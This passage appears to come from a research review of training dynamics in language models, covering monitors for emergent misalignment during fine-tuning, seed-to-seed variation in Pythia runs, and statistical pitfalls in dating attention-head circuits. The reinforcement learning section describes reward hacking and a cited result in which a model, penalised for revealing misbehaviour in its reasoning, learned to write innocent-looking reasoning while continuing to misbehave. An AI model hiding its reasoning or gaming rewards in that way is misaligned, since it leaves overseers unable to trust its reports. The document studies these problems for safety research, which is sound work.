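The length of the gap between the turn and the change in the model's answers may depend partly on how strongly the adapter acts. Suppose b turns towards a harmful direction at step 100 and then grows along it by 0.01 per step, and the answers change once the adapter's scale times this growth reaches 1. The answers then change at step 200 if the scale is 1, and at step 150 if it is 2. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a run in which a threshold made smooth change look abrupt.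 The model's preference barely moved for nine steps and then jumped in a single step.

Researchers can test when the harmful direction appeared by multiplying the adapter in a saved checkpoint, which requires no retraining. If enlarged adapters cause misbehaviour just after the turn but not just before it, the direction probably appeared at the turn but was at first too small to affect behaviour. The multiplier has to stay moderate, because pushing a model too far along any direction makes it incoherent. Wang and colleagues met the same limit when they added a feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations, and they stopped where 10% of answers became incoherent.

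### A replication that did not find the pattern

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

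The model did become misaligned, and the rank-one adapter turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase. In the later phases, the turn score rose and fell repeatedly, whether the advice was safe or risky. The gradient norm's only clear peak was near step 200, and the researchers considered it spurious. They conclude that no internal transition reliably predicted the onset of misalignment.

This is weaker evidence against the original result than it seems. Their plot of turns comes from the rank-one run, but the misalignment scores they compare it with and the gradient norms come from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. So the turn at step 200 could still have matched a change in the rank-one model's behaviour. They also used only one base model and based the internal analysis on one dataset.

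At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and with the lengths matched, the model became misaligned again. The difference in length had therefore changed the behavioural curve that any internal signal would have to match.

### Monitoring a run as it happens

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether internal measurements could identify dangerous checkpoints. Before fine-tuning, they found directions in the model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For harmlessness, they compared activations after an instruction to be safe and responsible with activations after an instruction that there were no safety constraints. At each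 checkpoint k, they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated

drift along a trait = (average activation at k − average activation at the start) · trait direction

Nghiem and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They fitted it on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

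| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the adapter | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The direction of the change was therefore much more informative than the size of the adapter. The same was true of models trained on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe training caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous training, yet no model trained on the safe answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

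But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Among 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a shorter lead would not have been visible. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they can count as early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues still recommend the monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

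An internal peak may also have nothing to do with misalignment. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) measured how the shape of the activation cloud changed during fine-tuning. Most of the change came in an early burst, and it was more concentrated than expected by chance in all nine combinations of seed and training objective. A developer who saw such a burst would still need to find out what the model was learning.

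Misalignment may develop more gradually than a sharp turn suggests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it usually increased logarithmically as the training loss fell. This is compatible with a sharp turn, because when the loss drops quickly, as it did in some of their runs, behaviour that changes smoothly with the loss can change abruptly with the number of training steps.

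### Signals that appear at lower doses

Two other studies found internal changes in models whose answers looked normal, but they varied the share of harmful data instead of following one training run over time. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One, which they called the toxic persona, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

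The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, while the misalignment test still gave 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the data was harmful for health advice, and 75% for code. This shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it would rise before the test score within a single run.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a larger difference in Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned it on medical advice and tested whether it declined to seek resources or influence it did not need. With 75% harmful data and reasoning switched on, the share of aligned answers was 1.2 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. Trait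 readings made with Nghiem and colleagues' code also changed steadily with the share of harmful data.

The internal readings had an advantage over the standard test, but Kaplan took them with reasoning switched off. Asking the model the same questions with reasoning off also revealed the change, without access to its activations.

### Full fine-tuning and ordinary post-training

Full fine-tuning does not produce a pair of vectors to follow, so the turn measure has no direct equivalent there, but the trait directions can still be used. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their LoRA monitor to full fine-tuning, it ranked checkpoints well but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within ten with full fine-tuning. As a result, nearly all of the change in full fine-tuning happened between two of their checkpoints.

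The monitor also needs examples of the danger it is meant to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues left out the harmful-advice datasets and the one on extreme sports, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed when the model started out misaligned. Wang and colleagues had an easier task than a developer looking for unknown problems, because they already knew the behaviour and had questions that elicited it. Their unsupervised search still ranked the toxic persona among the 100 features that increased most, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

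Ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, mixes many kinds of data and lasts much longer than fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that narrow datasets are an unrealistic substitute for post-training. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining chosen features during fine-tuning prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training. A monitor that tracked only those features might miss it.

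### Reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment also occurs in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment increased as training progressed. They did not report a rotation like the one in the rank-one adapter, and Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed alignment much less than supervised fine-tuning did, so a monitor might have a weaker signal to detect.

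Some related monitors look for reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) detected signs of it while a model was still writing its answer. This detection came early in the answer rather than early in training, and they trained their models on examples instead of with rewards.

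*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses activation probes during reinforcement learning. The researchers train each probe on datasets from outside the task and set its threshold to allow 5% false alarms. They then train the model against the probe's output, which gives the model an incentive to avoid detection. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed misbehaviour taught it to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. A probe used in training could similarly lose its value as a warning.

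## The same training repeated with different random seeds

A stage that appears in one training run may come from the architecture, data and optimisation settings, or from the random seed. Researchers can separate the two by repeating the training with other seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size often acquired the same ability at very different times.

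Baherwani and colleagues tested four abilities, each with a single prompt. For copying, the prompt was a string ending in "9" followed by the same string without its last token, so the correct answer was "9". The other prompts required repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in the Mary and John task. They counted an ability as present if the model's most probable next token was correct at the end of training, and dated its emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the correct answer and the one before it. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so these dates can be off by up to 500 steps, and a jump that looks abrupt may have taken several hundred.

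Copying emerged at scattered points throughout training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The Mary and John ability was often missing even in models about as large as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The test for this ability is stricter than a choice between two names, because the correct name must be rated more likely than every other token.

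Part of the scatter between seeds may reflect the choice of prompt, because one prompt is a narrow test of an ability. Even within a single run, emergence times varied between prompts for the same task. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, they analysed only the seven of ten runs that solved all of them. The other three had passed the original prompt but apparently failed a similar one.

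### Borrowing attention from the next checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues patched attention between neighbouring checkpoints to find out what changed when an ability emerged. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that answered correctly and stored each head's attention weights. Then they ran it through the preceding checkpoint, replaced one head's weights with the stored ones, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. The patched head still averaged the earlier checkpoint's value vectors, but used the later checkpoint's attention weights to do so.

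They ranked the heads by this rise and patched the top 16 together. They had first discarded heads whose attention to the first token increased at every position, since heads often put unused attention there. Patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more raised the probability further. In the copying task, the selected heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, which had both attended almost uniformly one checkpoint earlier.

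This shows that the earlier checkpoint could already turn the right attention into the right answer, but not that the missing knowledge was in those 16 heads. A head's attention depends on everything the lower layers have written to the residual stream, so a change in an earlier MLP could produce the new pattern. In an induction circuit, for example, the patched pattern already points at the token to copy, so the patch tests only whether the earlier checkpoint can copy it, not whether its previous-token step or matching works.

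The recovery also does not prove that attention was the only bottleneck, because patching another part of the model might have worked too. Gopalani and Hu tried a trained MLP in their small networks and found it did not help, but Baherwani and colleagues report neither such a test for Pythia nor a control with 16 randomly chosen heads.

The heads that mattered also differed between prompts. In the seven 410-million-parameter runs, the top-16 sets for different copying prompts shared 23% of their combined members on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one run the overlap was only 7%. The same ability in a single run may therefore involve partly different heads for different inputs.

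Experiments on synthetic data made it easier to see why the timing might be random. In one task, each output bit depended on whether three particular bits of a 16-bit input contained an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three does not help predict the output, so a network gets little signal until it attends to the right set of three, out of 560 possible sets. The loss fell in separate steps, each corresponding to one output bit, and networks with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times. Strengthening attention to the correct positions removed the plateau.

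Networks with more heads reached a lower loss on this task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a larger model has more chances to find it early. This could explain the Pythia results, but larger Pythia models also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

### Stages that recur across fifty runs

Broader measures of training vary less from seed to seed. Most of the runs come from a suite described in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 new runs to five existing ones. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches, so either could cause a difference between two runs.

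Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the models' activations. For every model size, the classifiers' scores began to improve around step 1,000 of the model's training and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The researchers call this period the initial learning phase, and the period from approximately step 10,000 to step 100,000 the critical phase.

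They also divided each run using statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model used these statistics to assign each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states, producing a "training map". The table gives the average step at which each change of state occurred and, after the ± sign, the spread across seeds.

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
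|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

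In the four smaller sizes, these boundaries clearly come from the training setup that all seeds share, but they may not mark real breaks in learning. Van der Wal and colleagues set the number of states to five for every size, and in the smallest models the last four states each last between 33,000 and 36,000 steps. Cutting a steady drift into roughly equal pieces would give much the same result. All the runs also share a learning-rate schedule, which could make the weights' statistics change at the same times in every run, regardless of which circuits were forming.

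Such regular timing makes it harder to match a stage with a circuit. If a state change occurs and a circuit forms at about step 2,000 in every run, so does any other change that the training recipe ties to that step. Repeating the training with different seeds helps when the timing varies, because researchers can then check whether the two events shift together. For the early state changes, Van der Wal and colleagues likewise consider the link between their states and circuits untested, and suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training to test it.

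### Two runs that left the usual path

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, the two runs with loss spikes, were the only outliers among the 50. Each finished more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on at least one of four benchmarks. Theirs were also the only training maps that returned to earlier states. Both runs entered the third state early and never reached the fourth in the usual way. These differences appeared long before their benchmark scores fell. The table excludes both runs, so they do not explain the wide spread in its last row.

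The map seemed to predict failure well at 410 million parameters but not at 160 million. A regression on the number of checkpoints each run spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final performance at the larger size and 3% at the smaller. The 99% figure comes from only ten runs, two of them far from the rest. The regression also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably, and stopping a run that late would save little compute.

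*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), which introduced training maps, recommends using many seeds because a small sample can miss unusual runs. If one run in five is an outlier, as it was here at 410 million parameters, a study with three seeds has about an even chance of including no outliers (0.8³ = 51%). Normal runs can also differ internally, as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found for the agreement circuits of the ten 410-million-parameter models.

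### When runs grow alike and when they grow apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. For two models that give the next token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)]

This is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, using five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. The models went through four phases:

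| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16–256 | Falls sharply | Overall token frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | Models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Models use context better |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models improved even as their predictions diverged. To see how this can happen, suppose that in some context the next word is "is" 45% of the time, "was" 45% and "has" 10%. Two models begin by giving each word a probability of one third, with a loss of 1.10 nats and no divergence. Later, one gives the words 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Both losses fall to 1.00, but the divergence between the models rises to 0.21.

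The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Across sizes, models trained with different seeds agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and more on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models were less alike at the end of training than at the start. A stage can therefore recur across seeds for one kind of word but not for another.

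Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase begins when in-context learning improves, and suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. The evidence is only that the timing matches, and the learning rate also stops rising at about this point. They list this warm-up as a possible source of artefacts. Their five seeds also include seed 3, one of the two outliers, which contributes to the late part of the 410-million-parameter curve.

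Runs can agree without having learned the same circuit. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models from different seeds gave the most similar answers to multiple-choice questions around step 1,000, when their scores were only starting to rise above chance. They suspect the models all preferred the same wrong answers.

### Can two checkpoints be at the same stage?

Suppose two runs have the same loss, and a researcher places both in the circuit-formation stage. If they are in the same state, they should react alike when something disturbs their training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) turns this idea into a test, using one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97.

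From each checkpoint, Truong continued training with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and then restored. A second continuation used the same batches without this pulse. The response is the difference between them after 500 steps:

D = log₁₀(test loss with the pulse) − log₁₀(test loss without it)

A response of −0.3 means the pulse halved the test loss. Truong repeated the pulse three times per checkpoint with different batches to see how much of the variation in D came from the checkpoint and how much from chance afterwards.

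Truong used five pairs of runs to design the analysis, then trained ten new pairs to confirm it. The two runs in a pair had the same seed but different weight decay. The new runs supplied 114 checkpoints, all from before test accuracy first reached 95%, grouped so that those in a group had similar training loss and a similar overall size of weights. After removing average differences between groups and between runs, Truong calculated

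reproducibility = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

which was 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0095) = 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.97. So checkpoints that looked similar on the usual curves reacted differently, and did so consistently. Some of this may reflect progress within a group, because each group covered a broad range of losses and weight sizes. Reproducibility fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, as chance differences between the repeats accumulated.

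Truong next looked for checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike, using 15 general measures of each network's weights, activations and optimiser. Within a run, these measures helped predict the response even after allowing for the losses and the size of the weights. To match checkpoints across runs, Truong paired each one with a checkpoint from a run with a different seed and the other weight-decay setting. Adding the 15 measures to the usual ones reduced the average difference in response between paired checkpoints by 16.1%.

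That gain failed a placebo test. Truong kept the part of each measure that the usual quantities could predict and shuffled the rest between seeds, which removed any real information about the individual checkpoint. The shuffled measures typically produced a gain of 12.9%, and in 30% of 100 trials they did at least as well as the real ones. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from giving the matching method more columns correlated with those it already had.

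The test failed to establish equivalence, but it could have missed a weak signal. When Truong added an artificial signal to the measures, the method detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real data. The matching analysis also used the same runs Truong had developed it on, and it left out measures of the frequencies that make up the rotation circuit. It is unknown whether a progress measure like restricted loss would match checkpoints better. For now, the same loss or the same position on a training map is not enough to conclude that two runs are at the same stage.

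### How an average hides a jump

Suppose five runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy on a task in a single step, the first at step 2,000 and the others at steps 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000. Average accuracy is 20% after step 2,000, 40% after step 4,000, and so on. With 50 runs whose jumps were spread over the same period, the average would seem to climb smoothly, although each run improved in a single step.

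Averaging can also create a false match with a circuit. Here are two possible sets of times at which a certain head forms in the five runs:

| Run | Task learned | Head forms, case A | Head forms, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The average curves are identical in the two cases, with the head's curve always 1,000 steps ahead of the task's, so only separate curves for each run show the difference. In case A, the head forms 1,000 steps before each run learns the task. In case B, two runs learn the task thousands of steps before the head forms, so the head can't be necessary for the task.

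Psychologists met the same problem in human learning. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each discovered a rule suddenly but at different times, and the group average rose gradually. They then used Hayes's backward learning curve, which aligns the learners at their moments of success before averaging, and the average showed the sudden jump.

For neural networks, researchers need to align runs both by training step and by the point where the ability appears. The second alignment shows whether a head reliably forms before the ability, as Howe did for previous-token heads and induction. Aligning by step is better for changes that the training recipe causes, such as the end of warm-up, because they happen at the same step in every run and the other alignment would blur them. Runs that never learn the task have no point where the ability appears,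 so they need a separate plot. Otherwise, the results will describe only successful runs.

Aligning by an event can also exaggerate a jump. Suppose that a learner's true accuracy is always 75%, and the event is the first block of six questions with at least five correct answers. Any block before it must have had four or fewer. On average, the block just before the event would score 59% and the event block 89%, even though the learner's true accuracy never changed. Smith and Ell ran further simulations to check for this effect in their human data and found it negligible. With a model, researchers can avoid it by using one set of questions to locate the event and another to draw the curve.

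An average across seeds may not describe any actual run, even if it is calculated correctly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output weights 80 times, and continued training each version on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of models scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, so it did not come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

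Averaging across seeds can also make training look more erratic than it is. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) plots its five seeds separately because each run was stable but followed a path far from the others. An average with error bars would have made the differences between runs look like instability within each run.

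## Selective choice of heads, scores and time windows

Researchers can find a match between a stage and an attention head simply because they searched many possibilities. A model has many heads, researchers can score each one in several ways, and a stage often covers a long stretch of training. If they report only the head that fits best, its timing may look meaningful even when the head is unrelated to the stage.

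### How many heads match by chance

Suppose that a model has 128 heads, as Pythia 1B does, and 15 checkpoints, as many as Olsson and colleagues had for their large models. The checkpoints mark off 14 intervals, and the loss curve has a bump in one of them. For each head, a researcher finds the interval in which some score changes most. If that interval is random,

expected matches = 128 × 1/14 ≈ 9

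So about nine heads would change most steeply during the bump even if none of them had anything to do with it. If the heads also change independently, the chance of finding no match is (13/14)¹²⁸, or about 1 in 13,000.

The average of nine holds as long as each head is equally likely to change in any interval. Whether the heads change independently affects the spread around that average. If they do, the count would usually lie between about 4 and 15. In a real network, a change in the learning rate might shift many heads at once, producing few matches in most intervals and a great many in one.

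Equal chances are also unrealistic because many heads change early in training, when the bump also occurs. If half the heads change most during the first three intervals, spread evenly among them, and the bump falls in one of those intervals, the expected number of matches rises to 64/3, or about 21. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives an example of such clustering in Pythia 1B, where heads that attend to the first token, the previous token, the current token and the induction target all reached the study's first milestones at step 3,000. The study's previous checkpoint was step 512, so any event between about 1 and 6 billion tokens would coincide with all four.

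Flexible rules add more matches. If the researcher also accepts the intervals on either side of the bump, the original calculation gives 27 matches instead of nine. Accepting a match on any of three unrelated scores gives about 26. Doing both gives 66, more than half the heads in the model. A single head named in advance and tested with one score has a 1 in 14 chance of matching. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that choices multiply in this way even when researchers are not consciously searching for a result.

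### Null distributions for head scores

To find out how high a score can go by chance, researchers can calculate it where they expect no effect. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* scores an induction head by its selectivity, the attention it gives the correct position divided by the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly. To build the null distribution, the study replaced the correct position with a random one 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints.

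| Step | 99th percentile of null scores | Highest null score | Highest real score | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.1 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.5 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 2.0 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

At three of the five checkpoints, the highest null score exceeded the best induction head's score. This happens when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position and the random draw picks that position. A single very high score is therefore weak evidence. The null 99th percentile is much more stable, and only about one head in 128 should exceed it by chance, so chance alone does not explain the 20 to 43 heads above it.

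Not all of them are important for induction either. The study counts a head as part of the induction circuit only if its selectivity is at least 50, which leaves three heads in the fully trained Pythia 1B. That threshold comes from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which set it on a 410-million-parameter model and then applied it to larger ones. A later check on Pythia 1B found that the three heads accounted for 94% of the damage from removing induction heads, and that lowering the threshold to 30, which gives six heads, captured the full effect. Depending on the threshold, the same model has three, six or 33 induction heads.

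Researchers can also choose among measures. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compared nine ways of ranking heads by their training curves on one model and preferred the one for which 97% of the top 30 heads belonged to a recognised type. Several others scored 93%, a difference of one head. The paper had a better reason for its choice in Pythia, where one of the other measures gave high ranks to heads that had merely lost their initial diffuse attention. The best of nine measures will tend to score higher on the model used to select it than on a new one.

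A null distribution can cover whole training curves as well as single scores. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tested whether each head's curve had a bend by comparing it with 20,000 simulated curves made of a steady trend and noise. After correction for the number of heads tested, 226 to 496 heads passed in each of the four main runs. When the rule also required a head's attention to become more concentrated by a minimum amount, 16 to 75 remained. The paper cautions that its simulation treats unevenly spaced checkpoints as evenly spaced, and that the test probably passes too many heads.

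### Pattern without function, and function without pattern

All these scores describe where a head attends. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026), who also wrote the two studies of selectivity above, tested whether such patterns show when a head starts to matter. Xu used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks.

Xu classified heads by what they attended to at the end of training, then went back to earlier checkpoints and set the outputs of a whole class to zero. For comparison, Xu removed five random sets of the same number of heads, drawn from outside the class. The result is a score for each measure of performance:

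z = (change without the chosen heads − average change without the random heads) / standard deviation of the five random changes

Damage means a positive score for loss and a negative score for accuracy. These are some of the results:

| Model and step | Heads removed | Selectivity | z for loss | z for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| Pythia 1B, 512 | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
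| Pythia 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 1B, 3,000 | First-token | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMoE, 100,000 | First-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 200,000 | First-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

At step 1,000 of OLMo 1B, the future first-token heads attended to the first token less than average, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 control standard deviations more than removing random heads did. At step 512 of Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads already had a sharp pattern, but the model did no worse without them, and its loss improved. In OLMoE, the first-token pattern became about six times as strong between the two checkpoints, while the damage from removing the heads hardly changed. Using attention patterns to date when these heads became important would therefore give a date that is too late in OLMo 1B and OLMoE and too early in Pythia 1B.

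The OLMo result is strong evidence that the heads mattered at step 1,000, but not that they were already doing their final job, because setting a head's output to zero removes everything it does. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* describes three Pythia heads that performed induction early in training and later attended mostly to the first token. Removing them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed and raised it by 0.3 points at the end of training. A researcher who classified these heads by their final role would call them first-token heads and might mistake their early induction for an early form of first-token attention. The study found no such change of role in OLMo, so it is only a possibility there.

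Selecting heads by their final role also leaves out heads that left the circuit during training. In the timing study, the early and final induction circuits shared only 29% to 33% of their combined heads. That study is limited by its single training run per model, and it lists only eight or nine checkpoints for each model, not the ten stated in the text.

The result for previous-token heads covers only that class of heads, at one checkpoint of one model, and Xu does not claim to know why it occurred. The heads that would use the previous-token heads' output may not have formed by then, since the timing study first found an induction circuit in Pythia at step 3,000. Whether the pattern counts as fully formed also depends on the threshold. A selectivity of 74 is well above the 30 needed to classify a head, but below the 100 that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* requires to include a head in a previous-token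 circuit.

### What five controls can establish

If the spread of the random removals were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, 6.1 standard deviations would be less than a one-in-a-billion event. Xu had to estimate the spread from five values. Allowing for that, and still assuming a normal distribution, about one random set in 400 would do as much damage. Without that assumption, researchers can use the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for comparisons with random models:

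p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

With five controls, p can't fall below 1/6, even if none of them matches the chosen heads. The repeated damage at other checkpoints is stronger evidence for the first-token heads than any single test.

A z can be large without a large effect, because it also grows when the controls give similar results. In two of Xu's tests on the finished OLMo 1B, removing one group of heads raised the loss by 1.85 nats with a z of 1.8, while removing another group, tested on different text, raised it by 1.44 nats with a z of 36.

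The apparent importance of a group of heads also depends on the measure used. The OLMo heads at step 1,000 were no more important than random ones when measured by loss. Xu considers accuracy the most reliable measure for the checkpoint tests, but elsewhere in the paper recommends looking first at the raw score the model gives to the correct token. For one group of heads in the fully trained Pythia 1B, z was 1.95 for the loss and −52.5 for that raw score. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either a borderline effect or a very strong one.

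Xu's general procedure also draws control heads from any layer, although removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. Xu's description of the checkpoint tests omits the number of first-token heads removed. Xu must have tested only some of them, because about 81% of OLMo's heads are first-token heads at the end of training by the timing study's criteria, which leaves too few others for a control set of equal size.

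The paper is a single-author preprint covering three models. Xu says it does not claim to give a developmental account and describes it as a snapshot of one checkpoint per model, although it also includes tests at earlier checkpoints. Those tests are best read as counterexamples showing that an attention pattern can be a poor guide to when heads matter. They do not establish how often that happens.

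### Whole components or single connections

The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look better than it is. Automated searches usually select connections between components, but many studies then keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. If the search selects three of a head's 40 outgoing connections, the test lets information through all 40.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five finished Pythia models, using a task in which the model sees a random sequence, then its beginning again, and must predict the next token. They repeated the search with common and rare tokens and tested the connections found in every condition. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% with only those connections intact, and from 51% to 99% with whole components intact. Keeping whole components inflated accuracy by 22 percentage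 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

Although they tested only finished models, the same problem could lead researchers to date a circuit too early. A few connections at an early checkpoint might seem to perform the task because the test also kept many others that the search had not selected.

Repeated searches also found different circuits. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same kind of input, yet the three circuits performed about equally well on one another's test data. If single searches at different checkpoints find different circuits, the model may therefore not have changed at all. Repeating the search on the same checkpoint would show how much the circuit varies when the model is unchanged, but this takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly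 ten per circuit, so three searches at each of 15 checkpoints would take around 440 GPU-hours.

### Deciding before looking

The simplest safeguard is to fix the window, the score and the threshold before examining the heads. In the earlier example, this reduces the expected number of chance matches from 66 to 9. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical threshold in advance also stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. The main drawback is that if a circuit forms just outside the chosen window, the planned test fails, and researchers need new data to confirm what they noticed afterwards.

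Committing to an analysis in advance does little if researchers already know the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model, look at the results and revise the analysis before registering it. The same is true of public checkpoints. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet, which means waiting for its release.

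Reporting every head addresses the nine remaining matches, because readers can compare the observed number of matches with the number expected by chance. This adds almost no compute, since finding the best head already requires scoring them all. But readers still can't tell from a full list whether the heads changed because of the stage or because something else, such as the learning rate, affected both.

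Matched controls address part of this problem by showing whether the chosen heads matter more than others. Each control should have the same number of heads as the chosen set, in the same layers. Using 99 controls instead of five lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/6 to 1/100 but takes about 20 times the compute. But more controls don't help if they are too easy to outperform. Every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found outperformed 100 random sets of connections, but those sets did not have to form connected paths from input to output.

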